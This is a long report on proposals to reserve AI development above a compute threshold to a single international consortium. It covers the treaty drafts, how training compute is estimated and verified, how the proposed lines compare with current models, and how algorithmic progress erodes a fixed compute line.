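# Setting and raising the capability lines reserved to an international AI project

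## What a reserved capability line is

A reserved capability line is a limit on AI development that binds everyone except one institution. Several proposals since 2023 would have governments found a single international project, called the consortium in this report, and give it the sole right to develop AI above a stated level, the reserved line. Companies, universities and national governments would all work below that line. No such consortium exists yet, and the arrangement is found only in papers, essays and draft treaties.

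The clearest version has three zones, separated by two limits on the computing power that goes into an AI system. Miotti (2025) proposes it in *Taking control*, a set of recommendations first aimed at Britain's AI Safety Summit of 2023. Only the consortium may build systems above the upper limit, which is the reserved line. A company may build between the two limits if it first gives a regulator positive evidence that the risk is acceptably low. National regulators would judge that evidence, and the consortium would certify the regulators. Nothing changes below the lower limit, where Miotti expects most AI work to fall.

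Existing law has only the lower kind of line. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of models above a certain size, but anyone who meets the duties may build them. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's figure by the end of 2028. Regulation can still work with that many models above the line. If everything above the same figure were reserved, one institution would build all of those models or, more likely, most of them would never be built, so the placement of a reserved line matters much more.

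### The units

Most of these proposals set the line by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. It is easily confused with FLOP/s, which measures operations per second. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts training compute at 2 × 10^21 FLOP for OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP for its successor GPT-4, ten thousand times as much.

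Compute is a proxy for capability, which is what people actually worry about. Belfield accepts the proxy because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it, and by then someone may have stolen or misused it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends that regulators use compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and let the results of that scrutiny inform the precautions. A reserved line relies more heavily on compute, because compute alone determines whether anyone outside the consortium may train a model.

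In the technical *Appendixes* to his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, counts data preparation and later fine-tuning toward a model's total training compute, along with the main training run. For a distilled model, which learns from the output of a larger one, he also adds the compute used to train the larger model. Otherwise a developer could pass off a very capable small model as one that took little compute to train.

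Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields with the methods available at the time. Researchers keep improving the methods, so the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model over time. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base date. If methods have become four times as efficient since then, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

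### Where the idea comes from

The division between work reserved to an international body and work left to nations is older than AI policy. In 1946, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written by advisers to the US State Department, proposed giving an international authority exclusive charge of everything "intrinsically dangerous" in atomic energy, such as uranium mining and research on explosives. Nations would do the rest under licence and light inspection. The advisers rejected a total monopoly because they thought it would be hard to live under and might lose the plan its support, and because they wanted the authority's experts to stay in contact with experts outside.

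*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also expected the boundary to move. One of its examples was denatured uranium and plutonium, which nobody could make into an effective bomb with the methods of 1946 without first removing the additives. The report classed small reactors running on this material as safe, but conceded that new techniques might change this, so someone would have to keep reconsidering the line. Similarly, an AI model below a compute line may be harmless with today's methods but less so with those available three years later.

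The AI version took shape during 2023. In April, Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) in the *Financial Times*. He imagined "The Island", a highly secure facility where experts would try to build AI far beyond human ability. All other attempts would be illegal, and nothing could go on sale outside until it was provably safe. He cited the European physics laboratory CERN as a precedent. In May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed a milder scheme, in which an international body would inspect any effort above a threshold of capability or resources, and companies and open-source projects could work freely below it. In July, *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023), from the London AI company Conjecture, proposed two compute thresholds, with mandatory oversight above the lower and prohibition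 by default above the upper.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) combined the single facility with the compute limit in October 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. MAGIC would have the sole right to do advanced AI research "beyond a defined capability level" and to train models above a threshold of computing power. The paper treats these as one condition, although a system could cross one limit without crossing the other. It proposes a figure for compute but none for capability, so in practice only the compute figure determines what is reserved. Member states would enforce the compute limit through cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of training runs, and would add controls on the supply of AI chips. All members would share the benefits of whatever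 the consortium produced.

Later proposals kept the line but changed the rules above and below it. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a ban that covers civilian and military developers, with no exemption for a consortium. It leaves research on very powerful systems to an agency that the parties would negotiate later. Belfield sketches a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies that would start with a pilot project and later absorb the remaining projects. Aguirre also exempts no developer and would close the top tier until there is an international agreement to lift the cap. The tiers below it depend on how autonomous, general and intelligent a system is.

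Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), an explicitly tentative note, proposes a project modelled on the international satellite organisation Intelsat, starting with a small group of mostly allied democracies. Other developers in member countries may cross the compute line if the project approves and overseers verify that the new model will not gain the ability to meaningfully automate AI research and development. The compute line therefore determines which models need review, and the capability to automate that work is what is reserved to the project.

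### Lowering the number and raising the capability

People who talk of "raising" or "lowering" the line tend to conflate the nominal line, which is the number of FLOP stated in the rule, with the level of capability the rule permits. The two can move in opposite directions.

Suppose the limit starts at 10^25 FLOP and training methods become eight times as efficient over the next three years (an invented rate, for easy arithmetic). If the limit stays the same, outsiders will then be allowed to train models with up to 8 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, so the permitted capability will have risen without anyone deciding to raise it. To keep the permitted capability constant, the agency in charge would have to cut the limit to an eighth, or 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP.

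Now suppose the agency has good evidence that somewhat stronger models are safe in general hands, and wants to allow twice the original effective compute. The rule for finding the number is

nominal line = permitted effective compute ÷ gain in algorithmic efficiency

which gives 2 × 10^25 ÷ 8, or 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The agency has raised the permitted capability, and a newspaper could truthfully report that it has cut the limit by three quarters. (Effective compute is itself only a proxy for capability, so a real agency would be less sure of its ground than this arithmetic suggests.)

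The two changes also need different justifications. Lowering the limit to offset better methods keeps the rule as strict as it was, and the rule loosens if the agency neglects to do this. Raising the permitted capability is a new decision to let more people build more powerful systems, and it should wait for evidence about safety. Keep the Future Human would let the international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that is "deemed safe and advisable", and suggests provable safety guarantees as the standard. Conjecture had already described both changes in 2023, with the prohibition relaxed on sufficient evidence and the thresholds lowered as algorithms improve.

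Hausenloy and colleagues emphasize lowering the threshold, because they expect advanced models to become smaller and cheaper to build. They note that the consortium could add to the problem if its researchers found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model and the method leaked. Others could then apply it to their largest models and get much stronger ones. The paper does allow the consortium's own models to become more capable, but the capability permitted to everyone else could stay the same. Miotti, in proposing a treaty, likewise expects dangerous systems to need less compute each year. The treaty's only explicit provision for loosening the threshold is that it "may be lifted" on compelling evidence that the agency can build human-level and superhuman AI safely. "Lifted" presumably means removed all at once rather than raised gradually.

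Another reason to change a compute threshold has little to do with safety. Belfield notes that the 10^26 FLOP standard for extra scrutiny is meant to rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. That is sensible for a rule about reports and tests, because it spares smaller developers the burden. But a reserved line that rose with the frontier would always cover the newest models and stop covering last year's, whatever they could do.

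### What a proposal has to settle

A movable line leaves four things to decide: what it measures, what triggers a move, how far and how often it moves, and who makes the decision.

Experts have not agreed on how to measure a capability line. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 of them, between August and October 2024, how far they agreed with 98 statements. They generally wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but disagreed about the role of training compute and the number of thresholds. The choice of measure matters because a line set in FLOP must be corrected regularly as methods improve, while a line set in tested capability requires tests that people trust.

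Miotti's treaty requires "compelling evidence" to raise the line, while Aguirre's annex requires "provable safety guarantees", a much stricter standard. Evidence might persuade a reasonable committee and still fall well short of proof, so the same findings could be enough to raise the line under the treaty but not under the annex.

The size and frequency of the moves get the least attention. OpenAI suggested an agreement to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, but did not name a rate. Miotti's treaty has the parties review the threshold at least once a year, but does not specify how far they may move it. None of these texts sets out increments, meaning successive moves of the line to new levels, with conditions for each.

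The last choice is who sets and updates the line. Miotti would let the consortium do it, which creates an obvious conflict of interest because the line defines the consortium's own monopoly. Aguirre would have an international agency agree on the limits with the signatory states. In 1946, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* asked which changes would need the approval of individual nations, which could go to a United Nations body such as the Security Council, and which the authority could make alone, but it left the answer to whoever drafted the charter.

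### The objection to exempting a consortium

When the text of Miotti's treaty appeared on LessWrong, a web forum where people have long debated AI risk, a commenter objected to exempting a consortium at all. The case for a compute cap is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, so on this view it makes no difference whether a company, an army or an international body builds it. If the line is low enough that crossing it is surely harmless, countries will want to cross it for their own critical projects, and if it is high enough to mark real danger, the consortium should not cross it either. The commenter also made the political objection that people can accept a limit without exceptions, but will not accept that something is too dangerous for them and fine for a more responsible group.

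Others reach a similar conclusion. In March 2023, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the *TIME* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that the world should "shut it all down". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a halt until superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) can be developed safely.

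The MAGIC paper offers a partial reply. Its consortium would start with models about as large as the largest then in existence, at GPT-4's level, rather than immediately crossing the danger threshold. It would work on designs that are easier to interpret and keep within bounds, aiming first for provably safe systems that match existing capabilities. If that succeeded, the consortium would expand slowly. If it could not show safety, it would stop building and wait for new evidence.

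This answers the charge that the consortium would be reckless from the first day. It also makes the exemption much narrower than it first looks, because the consortium may continue only once there is a proof. If no proof ever comes, MAGIC would be nearly the same as a complete halt, and the critic would have little left to object to.

The weak point is proving that a model is safe. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they lack substantial empirical evidence for safer architectures and point instead to a theoretical possibility. Miotti writes more bluntly that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". Even a consortium that had proved one model safe would then have to build a stronger one, and the MAGIC paper itself warns that some capabilities become evident only after millions of people have used a model. Small steps would probably make the surprises smaller, but the consortium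 still wouldn't know beforehand which step was the dangerous one, so a weaker form of the objection applies to every step.

A better argument for the exemption may be about pace. Forethought values even a short monopoly because it lets the developer slow down or pause for a few months, and makes it easier to protect the model from theft. The commenter is right that the technical problem is the same for every builder, but a builder with no close rival can stop when something looks wrong, which a company in a race often cannot do. This difference is not evidence that any particular level of capability is safe.

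The political half of the objection is stronger. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set political feasibility aside. Their promise of shared benefits gives governments a reason to join, but governments would still have to explain to a worried public why one laboratory may do what is too dangerous for all the others.

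## Lines drawn by training compute

If only a consortium may train the largest models, everyone else has to know in advance which training runs are too large. Training compute is the usual measure because a developer can calculate it before renting any chips.

### Estimating a run

A model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters. The training program feeds it text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Each token costs about two operations per parameter for the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out the adjustment. Hence the usual estimate:

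training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. For these, only the active parameters go into the formula.

Take DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model of 2026 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion for each token, according to DeepSeek, and its training text came to 33 trillion tokens, as The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reported. The estimate is therefore

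6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would make the figure more than thirty times too high. The rule also leaves out some operations, especially when a model handles very long texts, so a run close to a legal limit would need a more exact count.

### Checking the run

An inspector can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the running time and their utilisation, which is the share of their capacity that does useful work. A commenter on Greenblatt's LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* did this for the largest runs of 2026. About 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second, would deliver about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months at 40% utilisation.

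The two methods check each other. Suppose a developer declares a training run the size of V4-Pro's on 10,000 H100s. At the chip's 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, the run should take about four weeks. If the chips are still busy after eight, the developer has either had problems with the run or declared too little compute.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has the fullest procedure. Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must report the run before it starts, with all the code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, after checking that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the treaty's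 technical body can demand checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. The agreement prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP.

Miotti's treaty leaves most of this to the member states, but requires them to show that they can stop a run before, or immediately after, it crosses the upper limit. That implies counting compute during the run, since an estimate filed in advance would not reveal that a developer had kept training.

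Without the developer's records, estimates of training compute are very rough. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, publishes estimates for thousands of models in its *AI Models* database, where "confident" means within a factor of three of the true figure and "speculative" means within a factor of thirty. For developers who disclose little, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to chart industry trends, but no court should rely on such evidence to bar a company from training a model. Enforcing a compute line requires either the developer's cooperation or logs from whoever owns the chips.

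### The lines proposed so far

The proposals that name compute figures differ widely. Only Forethought's has a consortium working above its line. Miotti's and MIRI's bar everyone from training above theirs, though their figures would serve just as well as reserved lines if a consortium were exempt.

| Proposal | Lower line (FLOP) | Upper line (FLOP) | Rule | Reasons given for the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
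| Miotti, 2023 | 10^21 | 10^24 | Safeguards such as outside audits between the lines, prohibition above | Compute stands in for capability; no reason for these particular figures |
| MIRI agreement, November 2025 | 10^22 | 10^24 | Approval and monitoring between the lines, prohibition above | Lower: hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models of this size have seemed harmless. Upper: below the level expected to be dangerous, with a margin for better methods |
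| Forethought, January 2026 | None | 10^27 | Approval and oversight by the international project above the line | None |

MIRI based its lower figure on the hardware that the agreement lets people keep outside monitored facilities, which is up to 16 H100s or their equivalent. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, but two years to reach 10^24. The limits on unmonitored clusters and on training runs therefore depend on each other, and raising only one would open a gap between them. MIRI deliberately set the upper figure below the 2025 frontier, citing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap warships they already had.

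Working out what the lines would reserve today requires compute figures for current models, and those for the largest are partly guesswork. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026 and thinks Anthropic's Mythos 5 is probably one of them. Nesov, a forum writer, inferred this from chips and power supplies, and Anthropic has not disclosed a figure. Training compute is easier to calculate for open models. *GLM-5 Scales Up* gives 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens for GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which comes to 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the rule of six. DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, comes to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

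| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Against a line at 10^24 | Against a line at 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (forum estimate) | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1,300 times the line | Slightly above |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 times the line | Half the line |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 times the line | 2% of the line |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10 times the line | 1% of the line |
| GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10^24 | 7 times the line | 0.7% of the line |
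| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 times the line | 0.25% of the line |

All six are far above the two lower lines, 10^21 and 10^22.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, a stronger open model missing from the table, almost certainly falls between the two upper lines, along with the other open models. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives it 2.8 trillion parameters in total. To stay under 10^24 FLOP when trained on 30 trillion tokens, it would have to activate fewer than 6 billion parameters at a time, which would be very few for a model of that size. To reach 10^27, it would need about 60 trillion tokens even with every parameter active.

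A line at 10^24 FLOP would therefore reserve models that anyone can download today, including the budget version of DeepSeek's model. A line at 10^27 would reserve perhaps a handful of models from the richest companies, and every open model in the table used less than a hundredth of that compute. Training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and at that rate it takes a little over four years to grow by the factor of a thousand that separates the two lines. *Trends in AI* also lists the largest known data centre at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, it would perform 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour and 10^27 in about three weeks.

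### What goes into the count

A figure in FLOP is unclear unless the rule specifies which operations count, and the proposals differ on the number format. Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter formats run faster. Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, this definition excludes a run done entirely in 8-bit arithmetic. If an agency instead converted 8-bit operations to 32-bit ones by length, each would count as a quarter of an operation. The MIRI agreement uses the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so every 8-bit operation counts in full.

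Forethought's draft does not specify a number format for counting operations, and the choice could determine whether Mythos 5 is above the 10^27 line. If the estimate for Mythos 5 refers to 8-bit operations, as the hardware calculation above does, the model is above the line in 8-bit operations but well below it in 16-bit equivalents, at about 6.5 × 10^26.

The larger dispute is over whether to count compute used after pre-training, the long first run on general text. Developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good attempts. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends counting pre-training alone. Heim and Koessler argue that the known laws relating compute to performance describe pre-training, that fine-tuning adds little compute, and that recounting for every modified version would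 be a heavy burden. They estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. Adding 1% would hardly change V4-Pro's total, but adding 14% would raise it from 9.7 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25, above the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

Those percentages date from 2024, and the balance has since changed. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains that the drop came from OpenAI's focus on post-training. If a developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, counting both would double the total. Leaving out reinforcement learning may be tolerable where crossing a line only means more paperwork, but in a rule that reserves models to a consortium, it would encourage outsiders to pre-train up to the limit and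 then continue with reinforcement learning for as long as they could pay for it. Heim and Koessler themselves note that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

Synthetic data, which is training text generated by another model, raises a similar problem. The EU's AI Act suggests including the compute used to generate it in the total. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter of the generating model. If a model the size of V4-Pro generated 10 trillion of the 33 trillion training tokens, that would add about 10^24 FLOP, raising the total by about a tenth. Generating them with a model that has ten times as many active parameters would double the total.

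Counts of training compute usually exclude failed experiments. Epoch AI's figures cover only the final run, though it says OpenAI probably used more compute on developing GPT-5 as a whole than on GPT-4.5. MIRI's definition of a training run includes some experiments, because it covers large searches for good settings if they update the model's parameters.

#### Building on an existing model

The rule has to specify whether the original training compute counts toward the total when someone fine-tunes a downloaded model. If it does, a model made by fine-tuning V4-Pro for an hour counts as 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and a line at 10^24 FLOP puts thousands of hobbyists in breach. If it doesn't, a developer can take the most powerful open model available and train it further with almost as much compute as the line allows.

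MIRI avoids both results with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. That is about 1% of V4-Pro's pre-training, enough for ordinary adaptation but not for a large capability gain from compute alone. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, many of them already public, and thought it infeasible to stop people using them. Miotti's treaty would prohibit even possessing a system above the line, which in 2026 would mean asking people all over the world to delete models they had already downloaded.

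The separate limit has its own weakness, because it applies to one run at a time. A developer could propose a dozen runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same model, which would total more than 10^24 without any run exceeding the limit. Inspectors would see each of these runs and could refuse it. But runs just under 10^22 need no approval, so a developer could accumulate many of them unseen. A cumulative limit for each model would prevent this, but it would require keeping a record for every model's descendants.

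California's vetoed bill SB 1047 set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning a model it already covered. Neither approach handles model merging well. The Japanese company Sakana AI has combined open models, with hardly any new training, into one that scored higher on benchmarks than each of the originals.

#### Runs in several places

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were both trained across several clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. If four sites shared a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP equally, each site's owner would see 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of MIRI's upper limit, although the model would be at twice the limit. Compute therefore has to be totaled for each model, and somebody has to collect the figures from all four sites.

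MIRI's rule for hardware treats chips as one cluster if they share a building, have fast links between them or work together on a task. It also forbids moving small stocks of chips around to avoid monitoring. Ten hidden clusters of 16 H100s each would be covered by the law, but if nobody found them, they could in principle reach 10^24 FLOP together in about ten weeks, provided the slow connections between them did not waste too much time.

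### The case for compute

The main argument for using compute, made by Belfield, is that a regulator can know a model's training compute before the model exists, but usually can't know what the model will be able to do. The MIRI agreement limits compute for the same reason, though it describes limiting capability directly as preferable.

Compute is also harder to manipulate than test scores. A developer can deliberately score lower on a test and keep the underlying ability, but training with less compute and the same methods produces a weaker model. Heim and Koessler add that compute is cheap to measure, and that data centre owners can verify it without seeing a developer's code or data. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, lists much the same advantages. Heim co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it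 looks.

Both papers also praise compute lines for sparing small developers. Large runs are expensive, so a high line affects only companies that can afford lawyers and safety staff. This is persuasive for 10^27 FLOP, but much less so for 10^24. *Training Compute Thresholds* puts the chip time for a 10^25 FLOP run at $7 million, so a 10^24 run would cost about $700,000, and chips have become cheaper since. A university department or a small startup could pay that. Anyone who wants a line as low as Miotti's or MIRI's therefore has to defend it on safety grounds alone, because it could also affect small developers.

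### The case against

Training compute is only an indirect measure of risk. It correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, and each correlation is imperfect. Performance on some tasks gets worse for a while as models grow, and some abilities appear suddenly. How much harm a capable model does also depends on who has it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler make these points themselves and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They cite Hooker (2024), who objects that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. They think her criticism misjudges the purpose of existing thresholds, but they accept that compute correlates only weakly with risk.

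Training compute is a crude proxy for capability, as GPT-5 shows. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, its newer flagship, than for GPT-4.5, which had a disappointing reception. A compute threshold set between the two would have reserved GPT-4.5 to the international project and left GPT-5 open to everyone.

In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), the policy writer Dean Ball argues on economic grounds that a threshold gives developers another reason to use less compute, which they already try to do because it is a cost. He contrasts this with banking, where some laws apply above a certain size but banks on the whole still want to grow. Ball points to efficient small models, model merging and methods for training across distant sites, and concludes that regulators face a bad choice. If they keep raising the threshold, it covers only the largest companies while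 others reach the same capability below it, but if they leave it unchanged, it gradually covers much of the industry.

The first part of this argument is stronger against a reserved line than against the reporting rules Ball had in mind, because a company will work much harder to avoid a ban than to avoid filing a report. The second part depends on how dangerous one thinks advanced AI is. Ball considers a widening line a drawback because he sees little evidence of harm from advanced AI. MIRI, which thinks such systems could cause human extinction, would accept that drawback.

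Defenders usually reply that compute is only a first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) proposes testing every model above a line for dangerous abilities and restricting only those that fail. Testing every new model regardless of size would ruin startups and mostly waste effort. The article answers the worry about scattered training by arguing that no company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a secret run and then lie to the government about it. That is reasonable for the largest models, but not at 10^24 FLOP, where a run may cost less than a house in London. This is why MIRI's draft requires tracking chips in such small numbers.

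People who defend compute thresholds as a filter are also defending milder rules than most reserved lines impose. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* rejects compute as the sole test of whether a company may release a model. Pistillo and colleagues want a threshold to trigger scrutiny and to come with a way of updating it. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should have lighter and more reversible consequences, and that stricter requirements should apply at higher thresholds. Miotti and MIRI do nearly the opposite, setting a prohibition at one-tenth of the compute at which the EU asks for tests and reports.

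MIRI argues that setting the line too high is a worse mistake than setting it too low, because nobody knows where the danger begins and a line that is too high could allow a catastrophe. A line that is too low would deprive the world of some useful models, though the technical body can reduce that loss with exemptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. This is a serious argument for a low line, but it depends on a high estimate of the danger, and the compute figures are not evidence for that estimate.

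Of the three proposals, Forethought's is the closest to a filter, since its project can review and approve training runs above the line. A flat prohibition includes no such review, so if it blocks a harmless model by mistake, nobody finds out, because nobody trains the model. A consortium allowed to train above the line could provide some evidence about whether such models are harmless, by building and testing models of the size that outsiders want to build.

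## How better methods erode a compute line

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, the company's flagship of 2020. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the newer model scores far higher on MMLU, an exam in dozens of academic subjects. A compute line would treat the two models the same despite this difference.

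Researchers describe this change by the halving time, h, which is the number of months in which better methods halve the compute needed for a fixed level of capability. Suppose a rule starts with a line at L0. After t months, training up to the same line yields a capability that would at first have taken

L0 × 2^(t/h)

To keep the permitted capability where it was, the agency in charge would have to lower the line to

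L0 × 2^(−t/h)

If the halving time h is eight months, a line at 10^24 FLOP would have to halve three times in two years, falling to 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP. The size of this reduction depends on h, and the main estimates of h differ by a factor of four.

### Estimates of the halving time

Many policy papers rely on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and several co-authors, who compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance had halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months and cites a similar halving time of nine months for image recognition. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rounds the result to a threefold fall each year and infers that a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022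 would need only about 1,000 in 2024.

Ho has since criticised this estimate himself. It assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false, and Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. The data also end before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Compute and methods usually improve together, so their effects are hard to separate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, then uses it to compare models within three generations of Meta's Llama. Within a generation, Meta used the same methods and data for every size of model, so the differences in capability show what compute alone adds. Subtracting that from the progress of the best models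 leaves the part due to better methods. On average, the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, a halving time of 4.6 months. Depending on the Llama generation and the statistical error, the estimate could be anywhere from no change to a fiftyfold fall a year.

In the same work, the best models gained about 0.55 points a year on the scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. About 0.3 of those points would have come without any growth in training compute. This suggests that a fixed line would slow developers working at the limit to a little over half the usual pace.

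A consortium also has to worry about how soon others can match its models using compute below the line. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast the compute needed to catch up falls. Aaron Scher took several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and traced the least compute that had been enough to reach each one at each date between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was sixteenfold a year, a halving roughly every three months, and a weighted average was about sixtyfold, a halving roughly every two. Followers may move faster than leaders because they can learn from the leader's output, sometimes copy its methods, and know that the goal is reachable.

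Individual estimates of how much the required compute falls each year ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this range as a sign that the method is unreliable, and added that developers of newer models may have tuned them to the benchmarks. Scher's considered estimate is twentyfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. But even the commenter expected fast progress. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP in September 2025, and the commenter predicted that a year later someone would match its score with about 3 × 10^23. On that forecast, a line at 10^24 FLOP would cover the original model but not the one that matched it a year later.

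Other figures are lower. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Ho now guesses tenfold for all training including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and suggests that his guess could easily change.

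The last column of the table applies the formula to a line at 10^24 FLOP.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Line after two years, for constant capability (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study of language models | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 10^22 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 3 months | 3.9 × 10^21 |
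| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 2 months | 2.8 × 10^20 |

The strictest of these lines is about 500 times lower than the most lenient. The eight-month estimate is probably too slow now, because it leaves out post-training and all progress since 2023. Three to five months fits the newer evidence better, but no agency could defend an exact figure against a government that wanted a different one.

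### Do small runs gain as much?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that better methods help some sizes of run more than others, whereas most of these estimates assume they help all sizes equally. The team trained small language models of two designs, the transformer, which almost all current models use, and the LSTM, which it replaced. They also removed later refinements to measure how much compute each one saved. Most refinements cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, the changes they tested cut it by a factor of 7.9 in runs of about 10^15 FLOP. The total stayed under 100 even when they included other researchers' estimates for changes they had not tested. The 2024 study had implied a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

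Much of the missing gain seems to appear only in large runs. When the team set a more demanding performance target, which takes more compute to reach, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. They extrapolate to a total gain of about 3,400-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the training compute of notable models in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Epoch AI cautions that this is a very long extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP.

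Gundlach and colleagues think that methods at 10^16 FLOP may have improved only twentyfold in a decade, which would mean that the compute needed for a given result took well over two years to halve. A line that low would erode slowly, but nobody has proposed one. MIRI's draft treaty requires approval at 10^22 FLOP, which is close to the team's 2023 level, and its upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is 77 times that level. Developers who stay under that limit can already get most of the gains that depend on scale.

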